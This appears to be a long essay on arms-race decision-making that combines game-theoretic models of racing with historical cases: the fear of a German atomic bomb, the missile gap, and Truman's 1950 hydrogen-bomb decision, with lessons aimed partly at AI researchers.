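In these models, each side chooses its level of safety only once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two states decide repeatedly whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level after each round. Deploying the most powerful version available gives the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states. At the top level of knowledge, deployment carries no risk of disaster. A disaster is always worse than losing. Where several outcomes are possible, the paper studies the safest, so its results describe states that manage to avoid the most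 reckless one.

They found that a neck-and-neck race is not always the most dangerous. If the two states are bitter enemies and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with a cruder version of the technology, the laggard gambles while it is behind. Once it catches up, it becomes more careful because it can get the same performance with less risk. If the enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. They compare this with a foot race, in which runners far behind give up, those level with the leader can win fairly, and a runner slightly behind may be able to win only by taking a short cut.

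Safety research can also backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster at each attempt is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, they are much more cautious. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop being cautious.

The effects of information and of the gap between rivals vary across the three models, but higher enmity never makes a race safer in any of them. This matters for how questions are framed because enmity measures how bad losing seems. Leaders who believe that whoever is first wins everything will put enmity near its maximum.

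However, these models can't show that a frame starts a race, because the competitors are already in one when the game begins. Stafford and colleagues also keep the pace of research fixed, so a sprint by one state cannot make the other work faster. The evidence that a question can start a race therefore comes from the logic of the stag hunt and any historical evidence, such as the American fear of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

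### If the rival would race anyway

Some rivals will race no matter what anyone else does. Against such a rival, a government that asks "What would make both of us stop?" and then holds back gives up its lead for nothing. In both games, North would get 0 instead of 2. Jervis, who did more than most to explain the security dilemma, gave the worst example. British leaders in the 1930s assumed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what had caused the First World War. Their policy helped an aggressor because it was suited to an insecure Germany that wanted to keep the peace.

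North therefore needs to know whether South will race regardless of what North does. Let r be the probability that it will, and suppose that otherwise South copies what North does. If North races, it gets 2, because South ends up racing in either case. If North restrains itself, it gets 4 × (1 − r) on average, so restraint is better whenever r is below 1/2. This is true even in the prisoner's dilemma, because North never races alone. The result assumes that South can respond before North gains a lasting advantage from a head start.

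To tell which kind of rival South is, North needs evidence that one kind would be more likely to produce than the other. Evidence of what South can do won't settle this.

| Evidence | South races regardless | South races only in response | What could mislead North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Spending rises before North's and keeps rising when North cuts back | Spending follows North's up and down | Secret spending, or a scientific advance that prompts both sides to spend more |
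| Tests | Tests continue while North pauses | Tests slow down or stop | A gap in testing while engineers work on a new design |
| Deployments | Weapons that threaten North enter service as soon as they are ready | South favours protective systems and holds the others back | Systems that can both protect and attack |
| Responses to offers | South refuses small steps that North can check, or cheats | South accepts them and keeps its word | A weak South that refuses inspections to hide its weakness, or a determined one that accepts to gain time |

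Deployments also give outdated information about a rival's capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models competing AI firms, assumes that rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay. And North can't learn whether South would stop in response to a pause unless North pauses at least briefly.

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stressed that cooperation depends on each side being able to tell whether the other is cooperating. Jervis recommended inspections, and breaking a large agreement into small steps so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. But the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests that in a close and highly decisive race, inspectors who reveal exactly how far each side has got could make both more reckless. Checking only whether a test site is idle would be safer.

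An offer can be worth making even to a rival who is probably set on racing. Suppose North puts r at 60 per cent. Restraint is then worth 1.6 and racing 2, so without further evidence North should race. But North could first propose that both sides briefly suspend tests. North thinks the probability that South would accept is 80 per cent if South races only in response, and 30 per cent if South is determined to race. If South accepts, r falls to 36 per cent and restraint is worth 2.56. If South refuses, r rises to 84 per cent and North races. The two answers are equally likely, so making the offer is worth 2.28 on average, compared with 2 for racing at once. North should make the offer unless the delay would reduce its expected payoff by more than 0.28.

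## Were the races for the atomic bomb and the missile based on a mistake about the rival?

In the stag hunt, North began a crash programme against a South that was holding back. The United States twice came close to this position, because its rival was not making the effort Americans feared. American scientists pressed for an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first, and in the late 1950s American analysts pressed for more missiles because they thought the Soviet Union was far ahead.

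### The fear of a German bomb

On 2 August 1939, after consulting the physicists Leó Szilárd and Eugene Wigner, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. He expected a nuclear chain reaction in uranium to become possible soon. He wrote that it was "conceivable", though "much less certain", that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs (reproduced in Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

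Einstein (1939) gave his evidence about Germany at the end of the letter. He understood that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and he noted that the son of a senior German official belonged to a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium. Both facts suggested that Germany was interested in uranium, but they gave little indication of whether it would try to build a bomb.

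Roosevelt set up a small advisory committee, which slowly grew into the Manhattan Project, according to Letters of Note's *Einstein's one great mistake* (2009). For two years the government did little. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, dates the serious commitment to October 1941, after British scientists had pressed the Americans to act. Einstein later called signing the letter his "one great mistake", but starting the project took much more than his letter.

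American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). That June the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs would be ready. Compton had no access to intelligence about German work and assumed that German scientists were doing what they were capable of doing. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, but points out that it also helped Compton argue for speeding up the American programme.

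The Allies had other reasons to worry. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission, and the Germans quickly rebuilt a heavy-water plant in Norway after Allied commandos and bombers damaged it, according to HistoryNet. Heavy water is useful in a reactor, which can make plutonium for a bomb. But Germany would also have rebuilt the plant if it only wanted to study reactors, which was roughly what it was doing.

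### What Germany was doing

In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the German authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The army handed its uranium project back to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body. In June 1942, the month of Compton's warning, the armaments minister Albert Speer became convinced that trying to develop a bomb was futile, and started the V-2 rocket programme instead.

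Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) put the cost of the German uranium project at about 10 million marks in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*. The V-2 cost 2 billion marks and the Manhattan Project 2 billion dollars. Popp and his coauthors conclude that Germany never began a bomb programme, rather than beginning one that failed.

Part of their explanation is that German officials never asked their physicists for a memorandum on how a uranium bomb could work, and none of the physicists volunteered one. In Britain in 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote such a memorandum in only a few days, which gave the government something to decide on. Werner Heisenberg, the German project's leading physicist, was assigned to devise a reactor, and his description of a nuclear explosive took up half a page of a 42-page report.

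The historian Mark Walker has argued that the German scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply, but both sides accept that the German state never made the industrial effort that a bomb required. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have had a small chance of building a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a determined programme by about mid-1940. A German bomb was therefore possible but unlikely when Einstein signed his letter, and the chance of one had almost disappeared by the time the Americans fully committed to their own programme.

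### When the Allies could have known

By the end of 1943, the British intelligence services had become the first to realize that the German project was making no real progress. They had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and saw no sign of factories on the necessary scale. Peierls had also been reading German physics journals and was reassured by what he found. Popp and colleagues count some 500 wartime German papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by the people a bomb project would have needed. According to the Nuclear Museum, two Italian physicists told Allied investigators that a German bomb would have taken at least a decade.

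None of this was proof, since the Germans could have published harmless papers to deceive their enemies. But a bomb programme is hard to hide. The Manhattan Project employed about 485,000 people over its lifetime, and by the end of the war its Oak Ridge plants were using nearly 1 per cent of American electricity. Suppose that in 1942 there was a 20 per cent chance that Germany had a full programme, and that British intelligence had only a 10 per cent chance of missing one. If the British found nothing, the chance that Germany had a full programme would fall to about 2.4 per cent.

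In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the British that he agreed a German atomic attack was unlikely. But there were repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material, and its scientists had shown an early interest. Groves wrote that these things "must be explained away" before the Allies could safely disregard the danger. He was asking whether they could rule out an attack, not just whether one was unlikely, and no spy could settle that while Germany was still fighting.

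Others had begun to relax. In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was telling some of them that it *had been* in one. In November, the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies to look for German nuclear work, seized papers at the University of Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves was apparently still not satisfied until the Allies captured the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945.

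### From Germany to Japan

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined the work because he had convinced himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using a bomb (quoted in Miller, 2005, *Leaving the Manhatten Project*). Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

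No other scientist left for this reason. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls that colleagues most often said they stayed out of scientific curiosity, to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. Rotblat had also hesitated to leave. *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he had stayed, although unhappy, because the Germans might find a shortcut.

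Germany had never been the project leaders' only reason for building the bomb. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, wrote that atomic bombs might decide the war and that it would be very serious if the enemy got them first. Makhijani (1995), in *"Always" the target?*, describes a May 1943 meeting where senior officials thought the best first target would be the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. They reasoned that if the bomb failed to explode, the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from it. Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was amazed when Makhijani told him about this half a century later, because he had believed that Germany was the first target until it surrendered.

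In April 1945 Groves wrote to Stimson that the target "was always expected to be Japan". This was probably an oversimplification, since the 1943 discussion was speculative and Wellerstein sees some indications that Roosevelt might have used a bomb on Germany in early 1945 if one had been ready. But the same document, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), shows that by then Groves saw two reasons for the project that Germany's collapse did not remove. The bomb would help to win the war sooner and save American lives, and the country would be safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons.

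### What the Interim Committee discussed

Stimson's Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy, met on 31 May and 1 June 1945, more than three weeks after Germany's surrender. It recommended that the United States drop the bomb on a Japanese war plant surrounded by workers' homes, as soon as possible and without warning. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists some of the reasons members gave against a warning: the bomb might fail, the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and the weapon would lose its shock value.

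These are reasons for choosing one way of using the bomb over another. The committee also asked its scientific advisers how to use it. Their reply of 16 June, Atomic Archive's *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), begins by noting the request to comment on the "initial use" of the weapon. They went a little beyond the question by recommending that the United States first tell the Soviet Union, France and China about its progress. Another group of scientists had proposed in the Franck Report that the United States demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, the panel concluded that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender, and the committee agreed on 21 June.

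Historians disagree about how much of a choice President Harry Truman made in using the bomb. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) sets out the main positions. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think that Truman made a real choice among forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein thinks that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as a decision not to override existing plans. Groves's memoir supports Norris, calling Truman's decision "one of noninterference" in extracts reproduced in Isegoria's *American strategy was based upon the assumption…* (2025).

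### Why didn't the leaders go back to the first question?

Several people tried to reopen the matter. In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if the intended target were Japan. After Germany surrendered, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson asked Groves whether this might change the plan to bomb Japan. Groves remembered this as the first time anyone had seriously mentioned that the United States might not use the bomb. In July, Szilárd and some 70 other scientists petitioned Truman to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, but Belfield writes that Secretary of State James Byrnes kept the petition from reaching the president.

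Nobody had set a date or a level of evidence at which the leaders would have to reconsider. The news from Germany improved gradually, so the original reason for the project did not obviously end on any single day. Secrecy made wider discussion harder. The security chief at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat tell no one why he was leaving, so colleagues who had also joined because of Germany could not learn from his example.

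The cost of the project also gave officials a reason to finish and use the bomb. Makhijani quotes a War Department official, Jack Madigan, who expected Congress to investigate nothing if the project succeeded, and nothing else if it failed. In March 1945 Byrnes, then director of war mobilisation, gave Roosevelt a similar warning. Officials with this worry would have expected much the same reaction if the bomb was finished but not used.

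A review in late 1944 would probably not have stopped the project. The war with Japan was still going on, and American commanders later planned an invasion that they thought would need about 1.5 million men. A review might have made more difference to how the United States used the bomb or what it told the Soviet Union beforehand. Bush and his colleague James Conant had already warned Stimson in September 1944 about a global arms race and the need for international inspection.

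### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile on 26 August 1957, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States had failed tests that June and December. On 7 November a panel of experts gave President Dwight Eisenhower the secret Gaither report. He had asked for advice on civil defence, but the panel widened the question to whether the country could survive a surprise attack, and warned of a "missile gap".

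At RAND, a research organisation that worked closely with the Air Force, the question became how to deter an attack by a superior missile force. Daniel Ellsberg, who joined in the summer of 1958, recalled in a memoir quoted by Belfield that nearly everyone there was trying to solve this problem. They feared that Soviet missiles might destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to retaliate. Ellsberg and another young analyst did not join the generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

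The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, possibly by 1959 with a crash effort. The Soviet Union clearly had the technology, and the analysts assumed it would want as many missiles as it could make. The Army and Navy doubted the forecasts, but their dissents were sidelined, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. All three services had a stake in the forecasts, because predicting a large Soviet lead supported spending on the Air Force's missiles and bombers, and the Army and Navy were competing for the same money.

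In fact the Soviets had decided in 1958 against a large build-up of these missiles. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Americans who believed him were relying on poor evidence, but their rival had deliberately supplied it. Germany had done nothing similar with the atomic bomb.

Better evidence began to arrive in August 1960, when American satellites started returning photographs of the Soviet Union. John F. Kennedy was then attacking the Republicans over the missile gap in his presidential campaign, and Belfield notes that it is still unclear how much he believed in the gap and how much he simply found it useful. In 1961 a new National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed view of the American intelligence agencies, removed the basis for believing in the gap. The table also includes an earlier alarm about Soviet bombers,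 which Belfield describes more briefly.

| What the Americans feared | Forecast | What they later found |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bombs | Could be falling in 1943 (Compton, June 1942) | No bomb and no programme to produce one |
| Soviet long-range bombers | Hundreds (estimates of 1954–57) | 30 M-4 bombers in 1956, and only 93 ever built |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles | Several hundred by 1960–61, thousands later in the decade | 4 in 1961, when the United States had about 40 |

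The missile figures come from Ellsberg's 2017 memoir, in which he recalled secret papers he had read more than fifty years earlier, so the exact numbers may be inaccurate. But even if the Soviets had had several times as many missiles as he remembered, the forecast would still have been far too high.

### What the count of missiles meant

Ellsberg thought that the new estimate was also evidence about Soviet intentions. The Soviets could have built many more missiles in the years after their first test, and those years were their best chance to gain the power to disarm the United States. If they had let that chance pass, they probably were not pursuing a plan of world conquest like Hitler's.

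To see how strong this evidence could be, suppose an analyst was 80 per cent sure that Soviet leaders wanted the means for a disarming first strike. The chance that they would have only a handful of missiles by 1961 was perhaps 5 per cent if they wanted this capability and 80 per cent if they did not. Seeing only a handful should then reduce the analyst's confidence from 80 to 20 per cent. But technical trouble could also explain the small number. If that possibility raised the 5 per cent chance to 30 per cent, the analyst should still be 60 per cent sure that Soviet leaders wanted the capability.

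Few people could make this calculation, because the government classified the estimate above Top Secret. But on 21 October 1961, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric signalled to Moscow, in a speech Ellsberg helped shape, that Washington knew there was no missile gap. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and Belfield writes that the Soviets took the speech as a deliberate humiliation in reply.

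The build-up did not stop either, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. These were useful even without a missile gap. For example, missiles in hardened underground silos were more likely than bombers on open airfields to survive a surprise attack. That was a reason to have enough missiles to retaliate, but someone still had to ask how many were enough.

Belfield connects the Gilpatric speech to two Soviet reactions. The first was the test of the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded, on 30 October, nine days after the speech. That was far too little time to build the bomb, so the speech can't have caused the Soviets to build it. The second was Khrushchev's decision in 1962 to place missiles in Cuba. The speech may have contributed to that decision by persuading Soviet leaders that Kennedy was a risky militarist. This second link is more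 plausible, but Belfield's evidence for it is mainly that the decision came after the speech.

Moscow began a large build-up in the mid-1960s. The timing fits either a response to the American missiles or a plan the Soviets would have followed anyway. In a recollection reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), the historian Michael Howard says the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the idea that Soviet weapons policy was simply a reaction to American threats. Wohlstetter thought Moscow had a very different agenda.

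### Did the mistakes speed up the weapons?

Belfield argues that both programmes were sprints against rivals who were not sprinting, and that they mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. On this account, the Manhattan Project may have brought the atomic bomb forward by about a decade, and the missile gap the development and stockpiling of intercontinental missiles by about five years. Belfield suggests that the prospects for international control might have been much better if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953.

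It is well established that the rivals were not rushing to build these weapons, but it is much less certain when the United States would have built them without its fear of those rivals. The estimate for the bomb assumes that the United States would not have built it in wartime without the fear of Germany. But Bush told Roosevelt in 1942 that the bomb might decide the war, and if Roosevelt believed this, he could have approved the project for that reason alone. The United States was also already developing missiles before the first Soviet missile test and Sputnik, as its failed test of June 1957 shows. Fear of a missile gap could therefore only have led it to build them faster or in greater numbers.

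One reader objected in the online discussion of Belfield's essay that two chosen cases can't show a general pattern. American officials have also underestimated their rivals. They expected the Soviets to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Belfield had mentioned this example and the possibility that governments judged their rivals correctly in the naval race of the early 1900s, but neither changed the essay's lessons.

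Belfield meant the essay as a cautionary tale to prompt people, especially AI researchers who might one day support a crash programme, to check whether they were really in a race. Two cases are enough for that purpose, but they do not show how likely a government is to be wrong. Belfield gave some reasons to expect overestimates, including the incentive for military organisations and their suppliers to exaggerate threats, but accepted that the essay did not prove a pattern and that someone would have to study a much wider set of cases to establish one.

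Such a study should include other countries. In the 1970s the Soviet Union assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, and partly for that reason it built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had in fact ended its own programme, and President Nixon had announced this publicly in 1969. Open information about a rival therefore does not help much if nobody believes it.

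### Starting a programme and failing to review it

Another reader thought Belfield was judging the scientists with hindsight. Nobody in 1942 could be sure what Germany was doing, and a murderous regime might have become the only one with atomic bombs. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew, and the Bulletin article calls them "surely right" to push for the project in 1942.

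That defence applies to the decision to start, but not to the later years, when the evidence had changed. Suppose a German monopoly on the bomb would have caused a loss of 1,000, which an American bomb would have entirely prevented. Suppose the American bomb itself caused a loss of 50, made up of 20 in wartime resources and 30 in danger to the world after the war. The project was then worth starting if the chance of a German bomb was above 5 per cent, so a chance of 20 per cent in 1942 would have clearly justified it.

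By late 1944 the Americans had spent most of the money. If only 5 of the 20 remained to be spent, that spending and the danger after the war would total 35, and finishing the bomb would be worthwhile against Germany if the chance of a German bomb was above 3.5 per cent. British evidence had already lowered that chance to about 2.4 per cent, and the Alsos mission's findings then lowered it further. Germany no longer justified finishing the bomb, so the case had to rest on the war with Japan. An official who ignored the danger after the war would have counted only the remaining 5, and would have thought a 2.4 per cent chance of a German bomb was still reason enough to finish.

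The United States had less excuse for avoiding a review of its missile programme than of its atomic bomb project. In 1961 it was not fighting a world war and had yet to build most of the missiles it later deployed, so stopping early would have saved much more of the cost. Ellsberg later wrote that he and his colleagues had worked "obsessively, on a wrong problem". He thought they had also distracted people from the real dangers of the nuclear competition and helped make those dangers worse.

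## Was Truman offered a real choice over the hydrogen bomb?

When President Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, the Soviet Union was pursuing it too, so the threat was real, unlike the German atomic bomb and the missile gap. Whether Truman had a real choice therefore depends on which responses to the Soviet program he had the chance to consider.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Truman announced it on 23 September. On 5 October Lewis Strauss wrote to his fellow members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, that the time had come for a "quantum jump". He wanted an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, on the scale of the wartime atomic project if necessary. "That is the way to stay ahead," he wrote. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to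 Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, quotes the memorandum in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books.

The bombs of 1945 released energy by splitting heavy atoms, a process called fission. The Super would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make the explosion bigger, with no obvious limit. The Commission expected one Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody yet knew how to make it work.

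### Two ways of saying no

At Strauss's request, the Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. It asked them a broad question. According to the physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the Commission asked whether it was doing what it should for the common defence, whether the country would use a Super if it had one, and what the weapon would be worth compared with fission bombs.

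Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October. Oppenheimer (1949), in *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb*, reported that all eight hoped developing the hydrogen bomb could be avoided, while recommending more work on fission bombs, especially for battlefield use. But they thought a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and put the chance of producing one within five years at better than even.

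They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the Super. They argued that it might become a weapon of genocide, and that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from starting their own. They thought existing American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets ever used a Super, and they hoped that American restraint would set an example.

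The other two were the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they also proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Oppenheimer stated their position more clearly in his covering report, writing that the American commitment would depend on the Soviet response. This fits the account in *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), which shows that Fermi reluctantly concluded in 1949 that America would have to build the Super if the Soviets did, and that most of the leading scientists changed their minds about it at least once.

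The pledge had a practical advantage over earlier plans for nuclear control because each side could check on the other without sending in inspectors. Nobody could be confident that a design worked without exploding it, and the United States had just detected a Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory. Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that a hydrogen bomb test would be detectable too. If the Soviets cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

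### What Truman had in front of him

On 9 November Truman received the commissioners' views in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), a memorandum from their chairman. David Lilienthal and two others advised against building the weapon for the time being. Even Strauss, who had called for a quantum jump, joined Gordon Dean in recommending a secret approach to Moscow about controlling all weapons of mass destruction, followed by development if that failed or could not be done soon.

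This memorandum contained all the parts of a workable ban. Two of its technical premises were that a definitive test would probably require making a bomb, and that the United States would be able to detect the first Soviet test. The Fermi-Rabi condition appeared in one sentence at the end of the main text. But nobody had explained that these points together made an agreement the United States could check.

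Two weeks later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in *The United States Military Position with Respect to the Development of the Thermonuclear Weapon* (1949) that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that a unilateral American decision not to develop it would not stop others. Both points are hard to dispute, but neither is an argument against a ban on both sides. On 25 November, Strauss's *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) likewise advised against renouncing the weapon "unilaterally".

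| Date | Who wrote or met | Courses of action compared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1949 | Strauss, to the other commissioners | An intensive effort, or losing the lead |
| 30 October | General Advisory Committee | An all-out effort, an unconditional promise not to build, or a promise that depended on Moscow's response |
| 9 November | The Commission, to Truman | Not building for now, or approaching Moscow and building if that failed, with one sentence on the Fermi-Rabi condition |
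| 23 November | Joint Chiefs of Staff | Finding out whether the weapon would work, or holding back alone |
| 25 November | Strauss, to Truman | Developing the weapon at the highest priority, or renouncing it unilaterally |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman and his three advisers | Going ahead or not |

### Seven minutes

Ten days after receiving the Commission's memorandum, Truman asked a committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. The committee met only twice. The first meeting was so stormy that Acheson decided to negotiate with the other two separately until they had something to agree on.

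Acheson also talked at length with Oppenheimer and Conant. Gordon Arneson, his assistant for atomic energy, recalled in a television interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Acheson reacted by asking how anyone could get "a paranoid adversary to disarm by example". This was a strong reply to the committee's majority, who had offered no good reason to expect the Soviets to follow an American example. But it did not answer Fermi and Rabi, whose proposal relied on detecting tests. Bundy found no evidence that Acheson ever studied their proposal.

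On 31 January 1950 the committee of three agreed on its advice within minutes and went straight to the White House, where it met Truman for seven minutes. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead." When Lilienthal tried to explain his misgivings, Truman cut him short.

This exchange comes second-hand from Arneson, who Bundy thought had probably heard it from Acheson almost immediately afterwards. In the later television interview, Arneson again said that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it and then decided to go ahead, but he left out the remark about having no choice. Both versions include the question and the decision, so those are probably reliable, but the exact words are not.

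Like North's "Can they build it?", Truman's question pushes towards racing, but it probably did little to change his mind that day. By 19 January he had told Acheson that the Joint Chiefs' position "made good sense". Arneson believed that Truman had decided before his advisers did and would have gone ahead whatever they said. If so, the framing that mattered was in the earlier papers, which presented unilateral restraint as the alternative to building.

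### The option Bundy thought was missing

Bundy argued that Truman made the right decision given the issue as his advisers presented it. The Soviets could probably build the weapon, American restraint would not have stopped them, and no president could have survived politically if he had held back and the Soviets had then succeeded. But Bundy thought the advisers had made the issue "too simple and sharp". Truman could also have proposed what later became known as a test ban, under which neither country would set off a thermonuclear explosion large enough for the other to detect from a distance. Both could have continued their theoretical research while they negotiated.

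Bundy wrote that nobody presented such a choice to the president. That is slightly too strong, because the Commission's memorandum did mention a mutual pledge. But Truman never received a developed proposal with a method of checking compliance and somebody to argue for it. Hindsight shaped some of the details of Bundy's version, as he admitted, but not the idea. He thought one more discussion could have turned the Fermi-Rabi pledge into a test ban.

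That discussion never took place, partly because of secrecy. The members of the General Advisory Committee agreed to keep their advice secret, and there is no record of anyone asking Fermi or Rabi to say more. Even George Kennan, the head of policy planning at the State Department, did not know how many atomic bombs his country had. A senator let slip on television on 1 November that the debate was happening, and newspapers began to cover it seriously in mid-January. Truman responded by pressing for a quick decision, before the public could join in.

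The officials preparing papers for the committee of three also had little reason to develop the idea of a test ban. The Pentagon's representatives said little until their superiors had approved a position. Those from the Atomic Energy Commission mainly wanted to learn what military use the weapon would have, and the State Department's staff waited to see what Acheson wanted. To develop a test ban, someone had to connect the physics of detection with what Moscow might accept, and no single agency had that job. Truman's naval aide, Admiral Robert Dennison, had suggested a working staff that included Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant. Truman's advisers ended up with a less eminent and less independent group, and Bundy suspected that somebody had wanted one that was easier to control.

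The failure of an earlier plan also discouraged new proposals. In 1946 the United States had proposed that an international agency own and run all dangerous nuclear facilities, from the mines onwards, and inspect for violations. The Soviet Union repeatedly rejected this. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had all helped devise the plan and had learned how risky it was to seem soft on inspection. In autumn 1949 Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any less binding plan would cause too much argument inside the government to be approved in time.

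Arneson had spent two years at the United Nations listening to Soviet refusals. In 1954 a colleague asked him how the American negotiators could seem more flexible. *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Arneson and Johnson, 1989) records his suggestion that they offer to support the existing plan "or any other no less effective plan". Neither he nor anyone else knew of such a plan. A test ban would not have met this standard, because it would have left both countries' atomic bombs untouched. It was less ambitious than the 1946 plan but would have been much easier to check.

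Finally, the idea had no advocate. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a 5,000-word case for the Super, and Strauss and the physicist Edward Teller lobbied hard for it. Fermi and Rabi did not lobby at all. Oppenheimer, who could have been their most effective advocate, had said as late as 21 October that exploring the Super was unavoidable, but nine days later he opposed any development. Bundy suspected, but acknowledged he could not prove, that anger at the lobbying had driven Oppenheimer to this position and made a compromise harder for him to see.

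McMahon himself saw that the hydrogen bomb raised the question of arms control. In autumn 1949 he told the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to study the bomb in relation to international control, according to a 1950 committee publication. Others had made the connection much earlier. Galison and Bernstein recount that when Conant and Vannevar Bush warned of an arms race in 1944, the prospect of a hydrogen bomb was already one of their reasons for wanting international control.

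The sense of threat may also have narrowed the search for options. China had just become Communist, and the Soviet blockade of Berlin was recent. But secrecy, divided responsibilities and the memory of 1946 would explain most of what happened even if everyone had been calm.

### Did Truman decide anything?

The political scientist Warner Schilling thought Truman had avoided the real choice, and he subtitled his 1961 paper *The H-Bomb Decision* "How to decide without actually choosing".

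The wording of the orders supports this reading. In his letter to Lilienthal (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950), Truman directed the Commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible. He left the scale and pace of the work to the Commission and the Defense Department. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he told the public only that the Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

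The committee of three had reached agreement by giving each side something. Lilienthal got a general review of American strategy, and the committee advised putting off the decision on producing and stockpiling the weapon until after a test. Johnson got Acheson to remove a paragraph that would have explicitly postponed the decision on development.

The order called for a study of feasibility, but the only way to find out whether a Super would work was to build one and explode it, so the study was also a programme to make the weapon. Acheson recognised that success would quickly lead to production. The Joint Chiefs asked for all-out development on 24 February, and Truman approved it on 10 March, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014). The officials who wanted the bomb had turned a study into a full programme in less than six weeks. Schilling's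 description fits the January meeting well, but Truman had made a choice by March.

### Was it safe to wait?

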